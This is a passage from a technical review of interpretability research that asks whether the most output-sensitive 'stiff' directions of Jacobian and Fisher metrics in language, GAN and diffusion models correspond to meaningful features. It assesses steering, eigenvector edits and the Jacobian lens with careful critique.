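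| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2.9 × 10³ | 6.1 |

In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank is 17% of the 768 dimensions near the output and 2.4% at layer 3, so sensitivity is concentrated in fewer directions early in the network. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, only doubles between the output end and layer 3, so most of that spread is already present one or two layers from the end.

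The figures for the two larger models aren't comparable, although they look even more extreme. Wang and colleagues computed them inside the 50-dimensional subspace found using the random vectors, so the effective rank can't exceed 50, and the condition number compares the largest eigenvalue with the smallest of those 50 instead of the smallest of all 4,096. Because the eigenvalues inside the subspace are so concentrated, they conclude that it captures essentially all of the sum of the eigenvalues, but there could still be a long tail of small eigenvalues outside it. If the other 4,046 made up a tenth of the sum, spread evenly, the effective rank at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B would be about 12 instead of about 4.

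The choice of text probably matters as well. The larger models' spectra come from the contexts Wang and colleagues used in their steering tests on verb endings. They accepted a context only if the model's three most likely next tokens were all forms of the verbs under study and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Fewer than 1% of the sequences they scanned yielded an accepted context. If three tokens held all the probability, H and G would both have rank two. It is therefore hard to tell how much of an effective rank between three and six comes from this filter rather than from the model.

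### Are these spectra sloppy?

The sloppy models of cell biology had eigenvalues that covered many orders of magnitude and were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. GPT-2 Small's eigenvalues clearly cover many orders of magnitude too, but a condition number can't show whether they are spaced this way, because it uses only the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

The best evidence on spacing comes from Picozzi, who studied the eigenvalues of H in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that they fall roughly as 1/rank over ranks 2 to 80, rather than being evenly spaced on a log scale. If the 1/rank pattern held exactly from rank 1, the 80th eigenvalue would be one-eightieth of the first, and the five stiffest of 80 directions would hold 46% of the total. If the eigenvalues were evenly spaced, with each three-quarters of the one before, the 80th would be billions of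 times smaller than the first, and the five stiffest directions would hold 76%.

Neither pattern has a gap between large and small eigenvalues, so the number of stiff directions depends on the cutoff we choose. Under the 1/rank pattern, for example, about 10 eigenvalues are at least a tenth of the largest, and about 100 are at least a hundredth of it. These results are for H alone. J stretches some directions more than others, so the eigenvalues of G at an earlier layer may fall faster and may also follow a different pattern.

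Picozzi can also predict most of the spectrum of H without knowing anything about the model's concepts. He multiplies each token's probability by the squared distance between its unembedding row and the average row, in coordinates that standardise the rows. In nine held-out models, these numbers, sorted from largest to smallest, typically matched the eigenvalues at ranks 8 to 32 to within a factor of about 1.2. This works because each token contributes roughly one eigenvector when the rows of the likely tokens point in fairly different directions. A few likely tokens and many unlikely ones then produce a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. A model could have this spectrum whatever concepts it used to predict the next token.

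The choice of coordinates also raises doubts, as it did for the cell models. Replacing h with Bh for an invertible matrix B turns G into B⁻ᵀGB⁻¹, which can have very different eigenvalues. Zhang recommends comparing spectra in coordinates where the activations have equal variance in every direction. This is sensible, but estimating those variances takes a dataset of activations, which the method was meant to avoid. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) notes that within one architecture, normalisation layers leave only rotations as exact symmetries, and rotations don't change eigenvalues. The spectrum of a given trained model is therefore well defined in the coordinates it came with. It's less clear that equal distances in those coordinates have any significance in the model's computation, or that the spectra of two architectures are comparable.

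The obvious control is to compute G in a network with random weights. If the spectrum looked the same, it would come from the architecture and the output layer rather than from anything learned. This is possible because pulling G back through a layer, trained or not, can multiply G's condition number by up to the square of the layer's own, as Wang and colleagues prove. Nine layers with a condition number of 2 each could therefore increase it by a factor of up to 260,000. This is only an upper limit, and the small change across the layers of GPT-2 Small shows that a real network can stay far below it.

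Nobody seems to have published this control for G. The closest substitute is for weight matrices. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measures how far the main directions of one matrix line up with those of the other in each feed-forward block of a trained GPT-2 Medium, on a scale where independent random matrices score 1. The average over the 24 blocks was 0.96, but the twenty most aligned of the 1,024 directions scored about 5, and the twenty least aligned about 3. So training had left most directions close to random and changed a few a lot. If G behaves the same way, most of the useful information about what the model has learned would be in a few eigenvectors, with little in G's overall shape.

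### Testing the metric on reworded prompts

In November 2026, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues tested in *Prompt Geometry* whether G predicts how a model's output changes when its input really changes. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by swapping one token for another with a similar embedding. For every pair of prompts from the same message, they compared the distance between the two with the actual divergence between the model's next-token predictions. The embeddings are the residual stream before the first layer, so the same mathematics applies to them.

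Each distance's score is its Spearman correlation with the actual divergence, which is 1 if the two put the pairs of prompts in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. For Qwen3-0.6B, the Euclidean distance between embeddings scored 0.21. A distance based on the pullback Fisher metric, added up along the straight line between the two prompts, scored 0.84. For GPT-2 Small, the scores were 0.15 and 0.91.

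There are two reasons to be careful with this impressive gap. First, the Euclidean distance was unlikely to score well, because the variants were chosen to be close to the original and ended up at nearly the same distance from one another. Second, the Fisher distance uses the metric at six points along the line between two prompts, including both ends. Adding up the small changes along that line should come close to the total change, so a high score mainly confirms what the mathematics predicts. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that running the second prompt through the model would give the exact answer with less computation.

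The result that matters more for stiff directions is how well the metric does when it comes from a single prompt, since that is all an eigenvector at one input has to go on:

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

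The one-prompt score is even lower when we include only pairs of an original message and one of its variants, and use the metric at the original. For Qwen3-0.6B it is 0.22, about the same as the Euclidean score of 0.21. For GPT-2 Small it is 0.35, compared with a Euclidean score of 0.06.

The metric changes along the line between two prompts. Halfway along, the same step typically had about 1.6 times as much effect as at the ends in Qwen3-0.6B, and about 4 times as much in GPT-2 Small. In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B reply in French, the largest change of all 50 variants. The metric at the original message ranked this swap 26th, while the metric along the line ranked it second. Even a one-word swap can therefore leave the region that the local metric describes.

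Cavanagh and colleagues also replaced the Fisher metric with plain Euclidean distance between the two lists of output probabilities. For Qwen3-0.6B, this lowered the score along the line only from 0.84 to 0.81. Where they evaluated the metric mattered much more than which metric they used on the output. When they measured movement of the final hidden state instead of the prediction, the Euclidean version performed best. The better choice therefore depends on which kind of change we want to predict.

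### Steering treats stiffness as a cost

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Wang and colleagues wanted to do this with as few side effects as possible, and G tells them how large the side effects of a small step will be. Their concepts were three verb endings, such as the change from "run" to "runs". A linear probe on the final hidden state scores how strongly the model favours the new form, and q is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation being steered. They look for the change δ that raises the score by a set amount ρ and moves the prediction as little as possible:

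minimise ½ δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ

If G is invertible, the solution is δ ∝ G⁻¹q. Multiplying by G⁻¹ divides the component of q along each eigenvector of G by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, which shrinks the components along stiff directions relative to those along sloppy directions.

In the three-token example, suppose the score rises equally fast along both coordinates, so q = (1, 1). Ordinary steering moves along q, so it takes the step (0.5, 0.5) to raise the score by one unit. If the three tokens are equally probable, the solution that uses G takes a step of about (0.05, 0.95), almost entirely along the sloppy coordinate. By the quadratic formula, this step disturbs the prediction 34 times less than the ordinary steering step.

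In a real model G is too close to singular to invert directly, so Wang and colleagues first add a small multiple of the identity matrix. They also fix how much of each step goes along q, so that G determines only the rest. This allows a clean ablation in which the "Euclidean" version of the method drops the part determined by G and follows q alone, with everything else unchanged.

Wang and colleagues steered each context until the new verb form had reached 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the probability shared by the two forms. At each target, they measured the KL divergence among all tokens that weren't part of the concept. They compared methods at the same target because a method that barely changes the verb form's probability will also have few side effects. The table gives the median side effects of two alternatives relative to FishBack's, over all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small and the early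 and middle layers of the larger models. Of the five existing methods tested on GPT-2 Small, contrastive activation addition, which adds the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts, came closest to FishBack.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

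The ablation is the more informative comparison, because contrastive activation addition differs from FishBack in several ways at once. For very small steps, using G provably can't be worse than following q. In the experiment, an advantage remained at useful step sizes, though it was much smaller than the extreme condition numbers might suggest. The advantage also varied between cases. On Llama-3-8B, the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.90 to 5.13, so FishBack had more side effects than the ablation in over a quarter of cases. About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

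The 2.45 figure for Qwen3-8B warrants more caution than the others because it covers only the minority of cases in which both methods reached the target. On that model, the Euclidean version reached just 23–36% of targets, while FishBack reached 68–75%.

Wang and colleagues also tested what J contributes by steering at the same layers with H in place of G. Steering with H had 1.35 to 2.72 times the side effects of steering with G on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times on Qwen3-8B, depending on the layer. The results for Llama-3-8B mostly went the same way but weren't significant. So it helps to account for how the layers between the steered layer and the output change a step, as well as for the geometry of the output layer.

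Picozzi checked the same idea in 11 models. The reduction that G predicted in advance was close to the reduction that steering achieved, with a median ratio of 0.967 between the two. Picozzi also used G to score features from a sparse autoencoder. In each of 303 trials on Pythia-410M, a small language model, Picozzi switched off one active feature and measured how far the prediction moved. The quadratic formula's ranking of the trials had a correlation of 0.997 with the measured changes, compared with 0.896 for a ranking by the size of the removed activation. This is good evidence that G can measure how much a proposed feature matters to the output, though Picozzi notes that it doesn't show what the feature represents.

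None of these experiments tests whether stiff directions are features. FishBack gets its concept from pairs of words and a probe, then uses G to avoid the stiff directions as far as possible. A direction is stiff if a small move along it changes the output a lot, whether or not it is a feature.

Successful steering doesn't identify the direction the model uses for a concept either. Wang and colleagues prove that an error in the steering vector has little effect on the output if it lies along sloppy directions, as long as the concept score still changes by the same amount. Many different vectors can therefore produce nearly the same output. They conclude that the angle between a steering vector and the ideal one is a poor measure of its quality. For the same reason, a vector that steers well may point far from the direction the model uses.

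## Do the stiff directions at one input mean anything?

The simplest way to test whether a stiff direction corresponds to a concept is to take a step along it and see what changes. Researchers did this with image generators years before they tried it with language models, and the early results were encouraging.

### Faces and bedrooms

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent vector, into an image. In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) computed the Jacobian J of the image's pixels with respect to z. They moved z along the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the directions that change the pixels most.

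For one generated face, the first two eigenvectors changed the hair length and the way the face was turned. The third shortened the fringe, the fourth and fifth changed the background colour, and the sixth and seventh changed the hair colour. In a GAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, repeatedly following the top eigenvector moved the viewpoint smoothly around the room without changing what was in it. Nobody had given either network labels for these attributes.

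However, eigenvectors of the same rank changed different attributes in different images. When Ramesh and colleagues followed the top eigenvector from four faces, it changed head angle in the first, apparent gender in the second, hair length in the third and hair colour in the fourth. The attribute could also change along a single path. In a GAN trained on simple white shapes, one path first shrank a square, then turned it into a heart, enlarged it and began to rotate it.

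Ramesh and colleagues judged all this by eye and didn't report what share of the eigenvectors was interpretable. The closest they come to a count is for a GAN they trained differently, with a penalty that pushed the top 32 eigenvectors to line up with the first 32 coordinates of z. They describe 19 of its 128 coordinates. Three of the 19 share the description "hair color and hair style", and several others mix attributes, such as gender, fringe and smiling. So even after training designed to separate the attributes, the list is shorter and less tidy than the best examples suggest.

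The one numerical test used the white shapes, whose true attributes are known. A simple classifier had to identify an attribute from differences between latent vectors. It scored 92% with a GAN trained with the penalty, 85% with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the images, and 46% with raw pixels. This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but it doesn't test the eigenvectors of an ordinary GAN.

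For ordinary GANs, the leading eigenvectors were compared with random directions of the same length. The eigenvectors often produced the most drastic changes, but this is almost guaranteed. The average squared effect of a random unit step is the mean of all the eigenvalues, which is far below the largest ones when the spectrum is steep. A random step may therefore look meaningless partly because it changes so little. A fairer comparison would lengthen the random steps until they changed the pixels as much as the eigenvector steps did.

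### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from pure noise at time T and removes it in many steps until a clean image remains at time 0. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) looked for stiff directions in the partly denoised image x. They measured the response at h, the narrowest layer of the denoising network, instead of at the final image. Their directions are the top 50 right singular vectors of J = ∂h/∂x. Computing them took three to four minutes on one graphics card.

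Moving x along these vectors changed attributes such as age, gender, species and texture. Edits at time T made broad changes, for example to an animal's species, while edits at 0.6T changed details such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. Park and colleagues also labelled the edits by looking at them, and they do not say how many of the 50 vectors were interpretable. They note that users have to check by hand what each vector does.

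Park and colleagues' comparison with random directions is more informative than the one for GANs. Adding a random vector degraded the image, but first projecting that vector onto the space spanned by the 50 leading vectors produced a meaningful edit, such as a change of pose, without distorting the image. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers, so on average only 0.025% of a random vector's squared length lies in that 50-dimensional space.

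This supports the idea that the leading singular vectors span a meaningful space. It is weaker evidence that each vector is a concept, since a random mixture of them also produced a sensible edit. A person could probably name many mixtures, such as "turns the head and smiles", whether or not the network represents them as units.

The editing method also helps the images look natural. Park and colleagues don't simply add v to x. They use

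x̃ = x + γ[ε(x + v) − ε(x)]

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise and γ sets the strength of the edit. The network has therefore already processed the vector before it reaches the image. Plain addition gave edits with similar meanings but lower quality.

Some vectors mixed attributes. Adding a beard to a woman's face turned it into a man's, which Park and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, some vectors caused abrupt changes. The text prompt also strongly influenced the vectors. When Park and colleagues computed them with the prompt "lion", all three leading vectors produced lion-related changes, and with "zebra", the top five gave similar results. In these cases the leading vectors mostly reflected the prompt. The same problem is harder to rule out in language models.

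### An exact linear map for one prompt

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) examined the singular vectors of a modified Jacobian in language models. Most operations in a transformer can be written as A(x)·x, where x is the input and A(x) is a matrix that depends on it. If we run the model on a prompt and then hold every A(x) fixed at the value it had, the resulting map is linear.

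The Swish function, which some models use in place of a ReLU, is an example. It is x·s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) acts as a gate. At x = 1, the gate and the output are both 0.731. If we freeze the gate, the slope is also 0.731, and multiplying it by the input gives exactly the right output. The ordinary slope is 0.928 because it includes the change in the gate, so multiplying it by the input gives 0.928 instead of 0.731.

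Golden freezes three things: the gates in the activation functions, the denominators in the normalisation layers, and the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The derivatives of the frozen network form the detached Jacobian, with one matrix J⁺_i for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding x_i and adding up the results gives the final hidden state:

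h_L = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, so for that prompt the linear map is exact apart from rounding. The method needs no training and works for models whose layers have no constant bias terms. Golden demonstrated it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), included a compressed 70-billion-parameter model with a larger rounding error.

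The detached Jacobian can reproduce the model's output exactly at one input without measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in that input. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, Swish rises by 0.094. The ordinary slope predicts a rise of 0.093, but the frozen slope predicts only 0.073. The gap is larger for normalisation. Doubling a vector and then dividing it by its own size leaves the result unchanged, so the vector's own direction is perfectly sloppy. With the denominator frozen, doubling the vector doubles the result. The singular vectors of the detached Jacobian therefore describe how the model assembled its output, and they need not be the stiff directions. Golden also warns that the detached Jacobian is extremely different even a short distance from the input.

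The detached Jacobian is also dominated by very few singular vectors. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means the top singular value accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. Squaring exaggerates the concentration, though, because a second singular value a tenth as large as the first would add only 0.01 to the stable rank.

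### Inner concepts or a restated prediction?

Golden interprets the singular vectors by converting them into words. He multiplies an output vector u by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For an input vector v, he lists the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output vectors for this prompt decode to words such as "most" and "first", and the leading input vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens.

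It would be surprising if the top output vector decoded to anything else. When one singular value dominates, the matrix for a token is close to σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so the token's contribution to the final hidden state is about

J⁺_i x_i ≈ σ₁(v₁·x_i)u₁

Token i's contribution to the final hidden state points along u₁ or directly against it, unless the embedding x_i is almost at right angles to v₁. If one token supplies most of that state, u₁ has to point roughly the same way as the state, which by definition decodes to the likely next words. Finding the prediction in u₁ therefore confirms that the decomposition works, but we learn little about how the model computed that prediction.

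The lower-ranked vectors look more interesting. For the phrase "Will break", the second output vector in Llama 3.2 3B decodes to words including "promises", "confidentiality" and "ground". For "The broken", the second vector in Qwen 3 4B includes Chinese words for a vase, a bicycle and a window. Golden takes these as signs of abstract concepts and of representations shared between languages. But these vectors may simply be alternative predictions grouped by type, since "promises" could easily follow "Will break" and "vase" could easily follow "The broken".

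The grouping may come from the unembedding matrix. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed that matrix's singular vectors without running the model on any text and found that they pick out clusters of related words. Related words tend to have similar rows in the matrix, so a direction that raises one word's logit will often raise the others'. A list of synonyms is therefore weak evidence of a concept at an earlier layer. A useful control would be to decode random mixtures of the likely tokens' rows and check whether the resulting word lists look just as coherent.

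The intermediate layers provide better evidence. Golden computed the detached Jacobian from the input to each layer's output in Qwen 3 14B for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which the model completes with "only". At layer 25, the leading vectors decode to words such as "longest", "bridge" and "exit". "Only" becomes prominent a few layers later. By layer 33, the lists also contain "coast", "span" and "deck", and place names such as Kuwait and Edmonton. Most of these words would be odd continuations of the prompt, so they don't just restate the next word. Some restate the prompt, but "coast" and "deck" appear in neither the prompt nor the prediction. They could reflect associations that the model uses or ones that have no effect on its answer, and decoding can't distinguish these cases. Decoding also fails in the early layers, where the words are unintelligible.

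Golden also tried an intervention. He computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and blended the result into the activations at the same layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden sees this as validation that the detached Jacobian captures meaning, but the experiment is only a pilot, with one example for each of three models. Because it uses the whole matrix, it doesn't test whether individual singular vectors represent separate concepts. If the matrix is close to rank one, it also turns almost any prompt into a multiple of the same vector, which makes the intervention much like ordinary steering.

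### Moving through a classifier

In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) tested how moving the input affects transformers that classify text or images. They used the ordinary Jacobian J, the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to the input embeddings. One of their algorithms repeatedly steps along an eigenvector of JᵀJ whose eigenvalue is zero, recomputing the matrix each time, so that the output should stay the same. The other follows eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, so that the output should change.

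In one example, a classifier still classified an image of a handwritten 8 as an 8 after 1,000 steps along zero eigenvectors, but classified it as a 4 after 1,000 steps along nonzero ones. For text, Benfenati and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on eight hateful sentences and converted the changed embeddings back into words. Steps along nonzero eigenvectors tended to lower the probability of the original class more than steps along zero ones. Some predictions also changed along zero eigenvectors, which can happen because the steps have a finite size and converting an embedding back into a word moves it again.

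They also used the largest eigenvalue for each token to measure that token's importance. In a sentence that a classifier labelled offensive, the highest-scoring tokens included "politicians", "corrupt" and part of "deceitful". On a dataset in which people had marked the words that supported their judgements, the eigenvalue scores had an average similarity of 0.707 to the human markings. An existing method called Relevancy scored 0.700, and one based only on attention scored 0.583. The standard deviations were about 0.3, so the lead over Relevancy is too small to mean much, but the eigenvalues do contain information about which words matter.

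These experiments give little evidence about whether individual eigenvectors are features. At each step the algorithms pick an eigenvector at random from the zero or nonzero group, and Benfenati and colleagues don't interpret the eigenvectors one by one. Also, a digit classifier has only ten outputs, so JᵀJ has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the same space as the gradients of the ten outputs. If the network uses dozens of intermediate concepts, such as loops and straight strokes, ten eigenvectors can't include a separate direction for each.

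### A negative result in a language model

Andrew Mack, an interpretability researcher, reported a more discouraging result. His method finds steering vectors by searching for a vector θ of fixed length that, when added at one layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. When someone asked whether the first singular vector of the Jacobian between the two layers would work just as well, Mack said he hadn't tried it, but he had looked at the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of his objective at θ = 0. On one harmful request to Qwen-1.8B, steering with the first few eigenvectors did nothing interesting at any length he tried. He concluded that full optimisation was probably necessary.

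These eigenvectors should be the singular vectors he had been asked about. If Δ(θ) is the change in the later activations, the objective is ‖Δ(θ)‖². Since Δ is zero at θ = 0, the Hessian there reduces to 2JᵀJ, as it did for the biological models at their best fit. Mack's result is therefore direct evidence against stiff directions being useful for steering, although it is an informal report about a few vectors, one prompt and a small model.

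A reply to Mack suggested a different explanation. An objective based on the final token probabilities would discount directions that change those probabilities only at a larger scale. Mack answered that his objective measured changes in activations, and the commenter accepted that the objection didn't apply. It does apply to the pullback Fisher metric G, though. Suppose the model favours one token over another by 10 logits, and each unit step along some direction reduces the gap by 1. After 12 steps the other token is ahead, and the true KL divergence is 2.1, about 650 times the 0.003 that G predicts. JᵀJ doesn't have this problem, because the final hidden state changes as much in the first step as in later ones.

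*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, by Ayyub and Strand, reports a more positive result for the same kind of direction. The top right singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers worked as steering vectors, and finding them took about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. Ayyub and Strand tested them in Qwen3-14B on seven sets of questions about risky behaviour by advanced AI. Their model is about eight times as large as Mack's, and they scored specific behaviours instead of looking for anything interesting. A vector can shift answers on such questions without corresponding to a single concept, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

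### Why image generators may suit the method

A GAN avoids several problems that make stiff directions hard to interpret in a language model. The latent vectors that Ramesh and colleagues used contained between 3 and 512 numbers, and the generator has to build the whole image from them. The vectors are drawn from a normal distribution, usually with the same variance in every direction. Steps of equal size are therefore equally typical in every direction, and the inputs reach all directions, which may not be true in a language model. Ranking a GAN's latent directions by observability alone therefore leaves out very little.

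An image also shows the whole effect of a step at once, so a person can see directly that the camera has moved or the hair has grown longer. A small step in a language model changes thousands of token probabilities slightly and often leaves the generated text unchanged. A next-token prediction also omits much of what an activation holds for later tokens. Finally, eigenvectors must lie at right angles to each other. A few dozen attributes of a face could plausibly do so in a space of 128 dimensions, but a language model probably has far more features than dimensions.

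Diffusion models fall in between. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out that the latent space of a GAN parameterises the set of realistic images, while the noise space of a diffusion model is not low-dimensional. Most directions in that noise space lead away from realistic images, which fits the damage that random vectors did in Park and colleagues' experiments. The choice of metric can also matter. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a metric based on Fisher information instead of the pullback metric for cases where denoising is random and one noisy image leads to a distribution of clean images.

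Even in diffusion models, a vector's effect depends on the image. Park and colleagues transferred editing vectors from one image to another through the layer h. At time T, when the images were still pure noise, the same vector produced similar edits in different images. At 0.6T, the stiff directions differed more from image to image, and the transferred edits were no longer satisfactory.

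## What changes when sensitivity is averaged over many inputs?

The stiff directions of a diffusion model change from image to image, and those of a language model can change when one word of the prompt changes. But if a network uses the same direction for a concept in many contexts, that direction should stand out when sensitivity is averaged over many inputs. The two obvious ways to take this average can give completely different directions.

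### Two kinds of average

We can average the Jacobian, which gives E[J], or the matrix of squared sensitivities, which gives E[JᵀJ]. Suppose a unit step along some direction raises an output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The mean sensitivity along that direction is then 0, but the mean squared sensitivity is 1. A direction that marks negation might behave like this in a language model, favouring "yes" after one question and "no" after another, so that its effects cancel in E[J] even though it affects every answer.

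The mean square has a different weakness, which is that it gives a lot of weight to rare, large responses. The table compares three directions over 100 inputs:

| Value of J | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| +1 on 50 inputs, −1 on 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 on one input, 0 on the other 99 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 on all 100 inputs | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The direction with a steady effect of 0.5 ranks highest by the mean and lowest by the mean square. The exact relation between the two averages is

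E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + E[(J − E[J])ᵀ(J − E[J])]

The last term measures how much the Jacobian varies between inputs, and it cannot make a direction less stiff. Any direction with a large effect in the mean Jacobian is therefore also stiff in the mean square, but a direction that is stiff in the mean square may have no consistent effect across inputs.

E[J] maps a step in activation space to a change in the output, so we can see which words the step would favour, whereas E[JᵀJ] shows only how far the output moves. Computing either average requires a set of inputs, which weakens the claim that the method needs no dataset.

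### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes the "Jacobian lens", a method that uses the mean Jacobian to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes this general tendency with the particular way the model is using the activation there. Averaging over many prompts is meant to leave only the general tendency.

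At each layer, they take the derivative of the final hidden state at position t′ with respect to the activation at position t, for every t′ from t onwards. They then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data:

J̄ = E[∂h_L(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

The result is one square matrix, J̄, per layer. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives W_U J̄, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If we ignore the final normalisation, a token's row is the direction in which a small step raises that token's logit fastest, on average over contexts and later positions. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up information that the pullback metric G misses, since G covers only the next token.

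The lens reads an activation h by computing W_U J̄h, with the model's usual normalisation before the unembedding, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switch to the predicted next token. Averaging over only ten prompts was enough for the lens to recover known intermediate concepts better than two older methods, one of which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation.

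The lens directions are the rows of W_U J̄, not eigenvectors, so they don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, JᵀJ has 768 eigenvectors at each layer, but a Jacobian lens would have about 50,000 directions. The extra directions come from the unembedding matrix rather than from sensitivity, since J̄ only maps that matrix's rows back to an earlier layer.

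When directions are equally stiff, the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary, but the vocabulary rows for "French" and "plural" still give two definite directions. However, the lens can only be used to identify concepts that correspond to a single token.

### A small share of the activation

Since the lens has more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a weighted sum of its directions. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sparse sum, usually with at most 25 directions and no negative coefficients. They find it by gradient pursuit, a greedy search that adds directions one at a time. They chose a limit of 25 because, in the middle layers, adding a lens direction beyond about the 25th typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would.

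The J-space is the set of all such sums. It never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

This small part can nevertheless have a large effect. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the lens direction of the model's choice with that of another item, for instance "soccer" with "rugby", and left the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. They counted a swap as successful if the new item rose from outside the model's ten most likely outputs into the top five.

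They also wanted to know whether other directions for the same concept would work just as well. So they estimated a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the part in J-space, which held a median of 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swaps, with every change scaled to the same size:

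| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the network reduced the success rate for the rest of the concept vector to zero. Most of the variance in a concept vector therefore had almost no effect on the word the model reported, which is good evidence against ranking directions by variance alone.

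The experiment is weaker evidence that J-space contains the model's own units, because it measures changes in the words a model outputs, and Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from directions that change those words. We would therefore expect the lens directions to do well.

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test. In the prompt about webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts of this type, swapping lens directions produced the expected new answer 60% of the time. With separately estimated concept vectors, swapping the J-space part worked 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space coordinates fixed, so most of its effect seems to pass through J-space later on.

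The model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the model's depth. If the spider result arose only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The same direction can also serve several purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested prompts that apply different operations to one concept, such as naming the capital, language or continent of France. The same swap of "France" for "China" should change every answer to the one for China. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, mostly because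 the original number word's lens direction was only weakly active before the swap.

The model also uses some information without relying on these directions. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters are in each line. Numbers barely appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the prompt asked for the length of a line instead, numbers did appear in the lens, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the lens finds a direction the model uses to report the count, but not the one it uses to break lines.

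### How lens directions compare with SAE features

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features have directions close to J-space. Most of the others represent low-level information, such as syntax and bookkeeping. This may mean that the lens selects the more abstract concepts, or that it misses whatever the model has no single word for. The experiment with line lengths suggests that the excluded features can still affect the model's behaviour.

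They also measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to each direction. They fed the block a unit vector along that direction and divided the length of its output by the median length for random directions. For lens directions, this ratio rose to about 10 in the middle layers, while for the output directions of single neurons it stayed near 1. Among SAE features, the ratio was highest for those whose lens readings concentrate on a few tokens. The half with the least concentrated readings had ratios close to 1, like random directions.

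This only partly supports the idea that stiff directions are features. Some dictionary-learning features get a much stronger response than random directions, but many don't, and a search for strong responses would probably miss those. The measurement is also fairly crude because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a block may respond differently to a direction by itself than to the same direction as part of a real activation.

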